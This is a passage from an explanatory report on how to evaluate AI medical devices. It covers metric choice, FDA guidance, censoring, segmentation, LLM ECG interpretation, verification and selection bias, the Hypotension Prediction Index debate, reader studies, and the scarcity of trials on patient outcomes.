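The evidence for the score is also more limited. The company's table gives PPVs and the number of biopsies per cancer found, but not how many lesions fell in each range, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. The three PPVs could average 17% with anywhere from 14% to 68% of the flagged lesions scoring 1 to 3. If the share were near 14%, the score would rarely change a referral. PPV also varies a lot within the top range. *Published FDA Pivotal Studies Find DermaSensor has 96% Sensitivity*, a company press release, gives a PPV of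 61% for a score of 10, compared with 39.6% for scores of 8 to 10 together.

At dermatology clinics, DermaSensor reports "melanoma" PPVs of 10.3%, 20.5% and 47.4% for the same ranges. Its summary lists 88 melanomas in that trial, but the trial had 44 melanomas and 44 severely dysplastic nevi (abnormal moles that are not cancer). It is unclear whether the PPVs include those moles as melanomas.

Evidence for a binary result also applies only to the cut-off that produced it. Dermatology Times (2025) reports that the device had a sensitivity of 100% with many false positives in clinical studies, and a sensitivity of 86.4% with a specificity of 67.2% at an optimised threshold.

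### Three sets of advice on what to report

FDA's 2025 draft chooses metrics by the type of output a device produces. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, Van Calster and colleagues instead choose them by whether a measure is proper and whether it either ignores decisions or weights errors by their true consequences. Of the 32 measures they assessed, 17 had both properties and only F1 had neither.

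FDA also offers the *MIC-MET Tree*, a web-based decision tree. A developer answers questions about the task, the reference standard and the output, and the tool lists suitable metrics with definitions and software. It grew out of MIDRC-MetricTree, which FDA scientists built with university researchers at the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center. Imaging specialists and regulators reviewed the tool. Their review is evidence that its contents are sound, but not that developers who use it choose better metrics.

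| | FDA's 2025 list | Van Calster and colleagues | MIC-MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Four kinds of diagnostic output | Predicted probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome | Classification of medical images |
| Recommends | Several metrics for each output, unranked | AUROC, calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, plot of risks by outcome | A list that depends on the developer's answers |
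| Leaves out | Unordered classes | Devices that show no probability | Estimated quantities and outlined regions |

For a device that shows a probability, the FDA list and Van Calster's four essentials are nearly the same. The main difference is that Van Calster's essentials include a plot of predicted risks drawn separately for patients with and without the disease. A reader can use this plot to work out sensitivity and specificity at any threshold. For the invented study, it would show 50% of the ill patients and 6% of the healthy ones in the very high group. FDA's nearest equivalent, the predictiveness curve, pools ill and healthy patients.

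The main disagreement is about the metrics FDA lists for yes-or-no results. Van Calster and colleagues found all these classification measures improper at clinically relevant thresholds, except where the threshold is 50% or equals the prevalence. But they were judging a model's probabilities, so their objection matters little for a device that displays only "detected".

MIC-MET's question about the reference standard fills a gap in both of the other approaches, because the same output can need different metrics with different references. Suppose a program sorts scans into low, moderate and high risk. If the reference is a biopsy that finds cancer or doesn't, the company can calculate a likelihood ratio for each group. If the reference is a panel of radiologists who use the same three categories, the company needs a three-by-three table and perhaps a weighted kappa, which penalises two-step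 disagreements more than one-step disagreements.

DermaSensor shows the limits of all three. MIC-MET doesn't cover it because the device analyses spectra instead of images. Its score isn't a probability, and would have to be converted into one before it could be used in a calibration plot or decision curve. FDA's list applies, but the company has to use it twice.

### Unordered classes

Some devices choose between categories that have no order. One of FDA's examples in MIC-MET is software that identifies which part of the body each frame of an endoscopy video shows. Neither a single sensitivity nor a rising trend in risk can describe such a result. The basic tool is a confusion matrix, a table that crosses every true class with every answer. Here is an invented one for 1,000 skin lesions:

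| True diagnosis | Called benign | Called basal cell carcinoma | Called melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (850) | 800 | 30 | 20 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (100) | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Melanoma (50) | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The program is right about 91% of lesions but identifies only half of the melanomas. Averaging the sensitivities for the three classes gives 76%, which counts each melanoma 17 times as heavily as each benign lesion. Neither figure reflects which wrong class the program chose. Calling a melanoma benign could be fatal, while calling it basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that rarely spreads, would probably still lead to a biopsy. A company should therefore publish the whole table, with the sensitivity and PPV for each class.

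Merging classes can hide a weakness in the same way. DermaSensor's sensitivity of 95.5% combines results for three kinds of skin cancer. MedTech Dive reports 98% for basal cell carcinoma, 99% for squamous cell carcinoma and 88% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three.

### Risk over time

Sepsis ImmunoScore predicts sepsis within 24 hours, so researchers can usually find out what happened to every patient. A program that predicts death from heart disease within 10 years is harder to test, because some patients move away or leave the study before the 10 years are up.

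Suppose 100 patients are in a high-risk group. In the first year 10 have a heart attack. At the end of that year 30 others leave the study, and 12 of the remaining 60 have a heart attack in the second year. Counting everyone who left as healthy gives a two-year risk of 22%, and excluding them gives 31%. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each patient for as long as the researchers can follow them:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

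Here $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated share of patients without a heart attack by time $t$, $d_i$ is the number of heart attacks at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of patients still under observation just before $t_i$. In this example the share is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the estimated risk is 28%. The method assumes that patients who left had the same later risk as those who stayed. If patients leave because they are getting sicker, the estimated risk is too low.

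Chen and colleagues suggest forming risk groups from the predictions and comparing their Kaplan-Meier curves. Researchers can also use these curves to check calibration, since a group with an average predicted risk of 80% should have a Kaplan-Meier risk of about 80%. The c index, which extends the AUROC to event times, measures ranking. It is the share of pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk, leaving out pairs whose order is unknown, such as when one patient left the study after six months and the other had a heart attack after twelve.

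### Marked regions

A program that marks suspicious areas on a scan can correctly flag a patient but mark the wrong place. If 100 patients each have one lung nodule and the program flags 90 of the patients, its sensitivity per patient is 90%. But if it marked only harmless spots in 15 of those 90, it found just 75% of the nodules.

To count the nodules a program finds, the team needs a rule for what counts as a hit. Suppose a lesion fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the program draws a square of the same size three pixels too far right and three too low. The squares share 49 of the 151 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 32%. The mark is a miss if the rule requires 50% overlap, but a hit if the centre of the mark only has to lie inside the lesion. The team should therefore fix the rule before the test. Specificity per lesion can't be calculated, because nobody can count the places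 where a program correctly marked nothing. Researchers instead plot the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per scan.

Some programs outline a region so that doctors can measure it or aim radiation at it. The usual measure is the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pixels in the program's outline and the reference outline. It is F1 calculated on pixels, and large regions dominate it. If a program outlines a tumour of 1,000 pixels perfectly but misses a second tumour of 20 pixels, its Dice coefficient is 0.99, although the second tumour could change the patient's treatment. *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* describes a 2026 vocabulary of 207 metrics that links Dice to both classification and outlining. The vocabulary also covers event times and free text, but it defines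 metrics without recommending which to use.

### Free text

Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, can produce different text from the same input. Researchers can make this easier to test by requiring an answer in a fixed form. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro this way in February 2026, using 36 electrocardiograms, 24 of them from patients with an acute blockage of a heart artery. They asked each model to summarise the tracing, answer yes or no to a blockage, and give a confidence from 0% to 100%. They used the confidence as the score for a "yes" and 100% minus the confidence for a "no", so a "no" with 80% confidence became 20%. They averaged the scores over five runs and took the majority answer as the binary result.

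| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts, a network trained for this task | 0.96 | 96% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 0.81 | 54% | 92% |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 58% | 50% |
| Emergency specialists (majority of five) | – | 67% | 92% |
| Emergency residents (majority of five) | – | 63% | 50% |

Gemini's stated confidence barely differed between correct answers, where it averaged 94%, and wrong ones, where it averaged 93%. Its Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 that results from always giving a probability of 50%. ChatGPT's stated confidence was lower but also barely differed, averaging 75% for correct answers and 73% for wrong ones.

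The AUROCs describe an output that doctors would not normally see. A doctor who asks a chatbot once gets a single answer, which may differ from the majority answer from five runs. The runs often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.24 to 0.49. The metrics also don't cover the written summaries, so a model could score perfectly with a correct "yes" and a wrong description of the tracing. The results are imprecise because only 12 patients had no blockage. The interval for ChatGPT's AUROC runs from 0.66 to 0.97.

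FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for views on how to evaluate these devices before and after they reach the market. It is not guidance. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), FDA doubts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" are suitable for them. It is considering an approach like medical training, in which a device would first pass standard tests and then face more realistic ones.

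Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten abilities that the tests might cover. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Familiar metrics apply to several of the ten. Sensitivity and specificity show whether a device sends patients to hospital too rarely or too often. False confidence is a calibration problem, errors in calculated doses are errors in a continuous output, and repeated runs test repeatability.

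Other abilities, such as clear communication, need a grader. FDA is open to using a language model for this if it is independent of the device's maker and of the developer of the underlying model. But a grader's mistakes can distort the result badly when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a device's reports contain a serious error, and the grader catches 90% of bad reports but also condemns 5% of good ones. It will report an error rate of 6.7%. If human experts check a sample of the reports, the company can estimate the grader's own sensitivity and specificity and correct the measured rate $m$:

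$$\text{true rate} = \frac{m - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

Where there is no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The result can depend on which clinicians are chosen. In the electrocardiogram study, ChatGPT's accuracy was 67%, higher than the residents' 58% but lower than the specialists' 75%, though with only 36 tracings these differences could be due to chance.

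RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to broad claims of "competency" and asks FDA to test defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This seems right for choosing metrics, because errors on a defined task can be counted. According to RAPS, FDA's advisers had similarly named sensitivity and specificity for device-specific tasks as important, along with the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model invents).

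Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA does not explain how companies should set acceptance criteria for devices whose outputs vary. For example, two very different devices could meet a goal of 90% correct answers. One might be right nine times out of ten for every patient, so a majority of five independent runs would be right 99% of the time. The other might always be right for 90% of patients and always wrong for the rest, so running it again would not help the patients it gets wrong. To tell the two apart, a company has to run the device several times on each patient and report how the errors are distributed across patients.

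## What the metrics can hide: flawed study data and effects on care

A correctly calculated metric describes only the patients and reference results that went into it. If a study left out the hardest images, its sensitivity and specificity will both be higher than a clinic should expect. Even accurate figures don't show whether patients do better when doctors use the device.

### Images the device rejects

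Many devices check the quality of an image first and give no result if it is too poor. Chen and colleagues warn that some rejected images may be good pictures of difficult cases. Suppose two phone apps, A and B, use the same algorithm to look for a skin disease in 1,000 people, 200 of whom have it. App B always gives an answer. It finds 170 of the 200 (85%) and clears 720 of the other 800 (90%). App A is stricter about quality and rejects 140 photographs, half of which app B gets wrong. The table follows the three-row layout that Chen and colleagues suggest:

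| App A's result | Diseased | Not diseased | Post-test risk | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 150 | 30 | 83% | 20 |
| Negative | 10 | 670 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| Ungradable | 40 | 100 | 29% | 1.6 |

Without the bottom row, app A has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%, so it looks much better than app B. If rejections count as errors, the figures fall to 75% (150 of 200) and 84% (670 of 800), and app A is worse on both.

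Chen and colleagues call the second calculation a worst case. How realistic it is depends on what happens to people after a rejection. If a clinic refers them all to a dermatologist, 190 of the 200 people with the disease will get either a positive result or a referral. The sensitivity is then 95%, but there are also 100 unnecessary referrals. If people give up after a rejection, a sensitivity of 75% is about right.

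The trial of IDx-DR, the program for diabetic eye disease, left out 33 people whose photographs the program had rejected. If 24% of them had the disease, as in the rest of the group, counting all 33 as errors would lower sensitivity from 87% to 84% and specificity from 90% to 86%.

### Patients without a reference result

Verification bias arises when the device's result influences who gets the reference test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have cancer, and a device flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 others. Doctors biopsy everyone with a positive result but, because a biopsy is invasive, only a tenth of those with a negative one:

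| Device result | Cancer, all patients | No cancer, all patients | Cancer, biopsied | No cancer, biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

The true sensitivity is 80% and the true specificity is 90%. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82) and a specificity of 47% (81 of 171). The predictive values stay correct because the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same device result.

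The team can correct the estimates by counting each biopsied negative ten times, but only if doctors chose those patients at random. Suppose they chose the 83 most suspicious-looking patients and found 10 of the 20 missed cancers. Multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 100 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 44%. A study team should therefore choose the sample of negatives at random, or follow all of them long enough to detect missed cancers.

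Some studies can't be corrected this way. The main sensitivity figure for DermaSensor, the skin cancer device, comes from lesions that doctors biopsied, so it doesn't show how well the device detects cancers that doctors didn't biopsy.

### Errors in the reference standard

Even a perfect device can look poor if the reference standard has errors. Suppose the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 100 of 1,000 people are ill. It will classify 90 ill people and 45 healthy people as positive. Of these 135 people, a perfect device will classify only the 90 who are ill as positive, so its measured sensitivity will be 67%. This figure equals the reference standard's PPV, so it is lower when the disease is rarer. If half of the people were ill, the same device would have a measured sensitivity of 95%.

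Mistakes that the device shares with the reference have the opposite effect and inflate its scores. If the radiologists who labelled the training images also set the reference results for the test, the device may have learned to make the same mistakes. A device that matched this reference on every case would score 100% for both sensitivity and specificity while missing a tenth of the ill people. Recruiting more patients does not correct either problem.

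### Repeated readings and weak subgroups

Repeated readings from one patient count for less than readings from different patients, and a simple formula shows how much less. With $m$ readings per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between results from the same patient, $n$ readings are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten heart tracings from each of 100 patients with weak hearts are worth about 182. For a program that flags 90% of the tracings, the 95% interval for sensitivity then runs from 84.8% to 93.6%. The study narrowly misses a performance goal of 85%, which it would have met with 1,000 independent tracings.

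An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the device works badly. If a device finds 93% of cases in a group containing nine tenths of the ill patients and 63% in the remaining tenth, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. A study of ordinary size may not reveal the gap. With 360 ill patients, only about 36 would be in the smaller group. If the device found 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 59% to 86%, so the team could not tell whether sensitivity reaches 85% in that group.

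In its 2025 draft, FDA encourages companies to collect evidence on whether groups such as women, older people and ethnic minorities benefit similarly from a device. Outsiders can rarely check this from public records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices that FDA cleared up to 2023 and found demographic characteristics in only 31 of them.

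### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The choice of readings can distort results even when every reading is accurate. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, is a score from 0 to 100 that warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure minutes before it happens. The software analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. In 2018 the developers reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead, with hypotension defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

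Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, thought the ROC curve looked too good. At one threshold the index seemed to catch more than 60% of episodes with almost no false alarms. They traced this to how the developers had selected readings:

- for hypotension, they took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each episode, whatever the blood pressure was at that moment;
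- for no hypotension, they took the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure never fell to 75 mmHg or below.

In these data, every reading below 75 therefore came before hypotension. In real operations, many patients have a pressure of 70 for a while and then recover.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen showed the effect with a simulation, and a simpler calculation illustrates it. Suppose readings before hypotension average 75 mmHg and other readings average 85 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 10. Blood pressure alone predicts hypotension with an AUROC of 0.76. If a researcher deletes every reading below 75 mmHg from the group not followed by hypotension, the AUROC rises to 0.84, and an alarm that sounds below 75 mmHg catches half of the episodes with no false alarms.

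Anaesthetists already watch blood pressure, so Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that the index is useful only to the extent that it predicts better than current pressure. The 2018 paper compared it with recent changes in pressure, a much weaker predictor. Of the eight later validation studies that they knew of, three selected readings in the same way, and only one compared the index with current pressure. In that study the index did much better (AUROC 0.926 against 0.807), but its ROC curve had the same suspicious shape. In a study that avoided the biased selection, the index had an AUROC of 0.768, though the study included only 77 episodes. In an accompanying editorial, Wijeysundera (2022) called for rigorous validation free of selection bias.

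The developers and other researchers replied with a reanalysis. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, pooled nine earlier studies with 2,022 patients and 4,152,124 readings. Five of the 14 researchers were Edwards employees. Besides repeating the original method, they worked forwards, checking after almost every reading whether hypotension followed. These are the AUROCs for patients with a pressure line in an artery:

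| Time ahead | Index, original method | Index, forward method | Blood pressure, forward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately whichever method they use. The table supports that, and it suggests that the selection bias inflated the AUROC by only about 0.03 at five minutes and hardly at all at longer intervals. But it also supports the critics' main point, because plain blood pressure did at least as well. (The 95% intervals are about 0.02 wide despite the millions of readings, because the researchers allowed for repeated measurements from the same patient.)

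They give several reasons for still preferring the index. They argue that it is not a copy of blood pressure, since at a pressure of 75 the index could be anywhere from 7 to 98. They also regard blood pressure's high AUROC as a statistical artefact, because almost any measurement predicts its own value a short time later. Heart rate, for instance, predicted a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.973. This explains blood pressure's high AUROC, but doesn't make blood pressure less useful to an anaesthetist who can already see it on the monitor.

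Their practical objection is stronger. Only 18% of readings of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating every patient at that pressure would mean a lot of unnecessary treatment. However, this favours the index only if its own alarms are right more often. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, a study of 100 patients, found a PPV of 31.9% for the index's standard alarm, at a score above 85, and 32.9% for a simple alarm at 72 mmHg.

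The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and current blood pressure in 100 patients, which helps explain the tie. Two predictors that put readings in almost the same order must have almost the same AUROC. Extreme values like the 7 and the 98 can occur among millions of readings without much effect on this similarity. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, suggest that the biased training data may have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from blood pressure.

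A later analysis by Davies and others reports a far higher success rate, with "haemodynamic instability" following 94.6% of alarms within 15 minutes. But instability was defined much more broadly than hypotension and included, for example, low cardiac output. Lowering the alarm level from 85 to 50 reduced the figure only to 91.4%. This suggests instability was very common whatever the index value, so the 94.6% means little without the rate among patients who had no alarm.

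*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the alarms help patients by randomly assigning 917 patients at 28 hospitals to treatment guided by the index or to standard care. Moderate or severe kidney injury, which low blood pressure may cause, occurred in 6.1% of the index-guided group and 7.0% of the standard-care group. The risk ratio was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.49, so the trial can't exclude either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. It also didn't record blood pressure during surgery or how closely doctors followed the protocol.

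*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients treated with the index spent about 21 minutes less with low blood pressure, but had no fewer deaths, complications or kidney injuries. The evidence for less hypotension comes from seven small trials with 617 patients in total. Doctors in these trials knew which patients were in which group, so they may have paid more attention to blood pressure in patients treated with the index. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point out that an ordinary alarm at 75 mmHg might achieve the same reduction.

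### Reader studies

Many devices advise a doctor who makes the final decision. Companies often test these devices with a reader study, in which doctors do the same task with and without the device.

A device's own accuracy isn't enough to predict how well clinicians will perform with it. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and a program finds 90, including 15 of the 20 that the radiologist misses. If the radiologist accepts all 15, the total is 95. If the radiologist accepts only five, the total is 85. If the radiologist also dismisses the five cancers that they would have found alone but the program didn't mark, the total is 80, the same as without the program.

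In one common design, every doctor reads every scan twice, once with the device and once without it. Half the doctors start with the device, and the readings are several weeks apart so that doctors forget the first one. In a quicker design, doctors record an answer, look at the device's result and then revise their answer if they wish. This design suits a device meant as a second opinion. It reveals little about a device whose marks doctors see from the start, because those marks may draw attention away from the rest of the scan.

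The precision of a reader study depends on the number of doctors as well as the number of scans. If the true gain in sensitivity varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a study with five doctors will estimate the average gain with a standard error of at least $4/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.8 points, however many scans they read. Doctors may also behave differently in a study, where disease is often more common than in their clinic and no patient depends on the answer. Reader studies also measure doctors' decisions rather than patients' health, which improves only if treating the additional cancers found is beneficial.

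### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model that predicts a patient's outcome can also change it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that such a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the hospital treats patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%:

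| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survival when all are treated | Survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The hospital now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who benefited from it, and 20 more of them die within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

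A calibration check would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survived. But if the hospital then recalibrated the model to predict 20%, the model would be perfectly calibrated, its AUROC would still be 0.71, and the same patients would still go without treatment. Net benefit calculated from the new data would not reveal the harm either, because the calculation takes the value of treatment as given.

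Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved treatment. If a predicted 40% chance of survival is correct for a group under both the old and new policies, the group's survival has not changed, so either its treatment stayed the same or the treatment doesn't affect survival.

A model can also score worse because it helps patients. Suppose 1,000 untreated people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 have a 5% risk. A model identifies the high-risk group, and a drug halves their risk. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but the AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the groups' risks are now closer, at 10% and 5%. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUROC would be making a mistake. Studies of the Hypotension Prediction Index have the same problem. Davies and colleagues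 note that when an anaesthetist responds to an alarm and prevents hypotension, the study counts the alarm as false.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show with simulations that harmful models of this kind can arise without extreme treatment effects, but they give no example from a real hospital. Their argument applies to predictions of future events, not to a device that finds a tumour already present on a scan, because later treatment can't change what the scan showed. For models that guide treatment, they recommend randomly choosing which doctors get access and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other aspects of care may have changed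 in the meantime.

### How many devices have outcome evidence

Few companies seem to have run such trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, using FDA's public list and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. They used software to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality", and to collect trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages. Reviewers extracted each trial's details by hand.

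Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results on the trial register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Nine reported results by subgroup, including three by race or ethnicity.

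The count of three is probably too low. Some of FDA's summary pages were inaccessible, and the researchers did not systematically look for unregistered studies. A summary also can't include a trial that independent researchers start after FDA has authorised the device. The count also excludes trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. Inclusion in the count means that somebody tested whether a device helped patients, not that it did. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't say whether AI devices are unusual in this respect.

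Other reviews used looser criteria and also found gaps. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that 505 of 903 AI devices (56%) had a clinical performance study of any kind when the FDA cleared them. The review of 691 devices found that six had data from randomised trials.

Some devices need an outcome trial more than others. If software measures ejection fraction as well as cardiologists do, and earlier trials have shown which patients benefit from treatment, that accuracy may be enough. The Hypotension Prediction Index needed its own trials because nobody had established that preventing brief falls in blood pressure protects patients.

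Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies run trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance, but 2,000 would be too few for some outcomes. If 7% of patients have a kidney injury under standard care, a trial would need about 5,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate.
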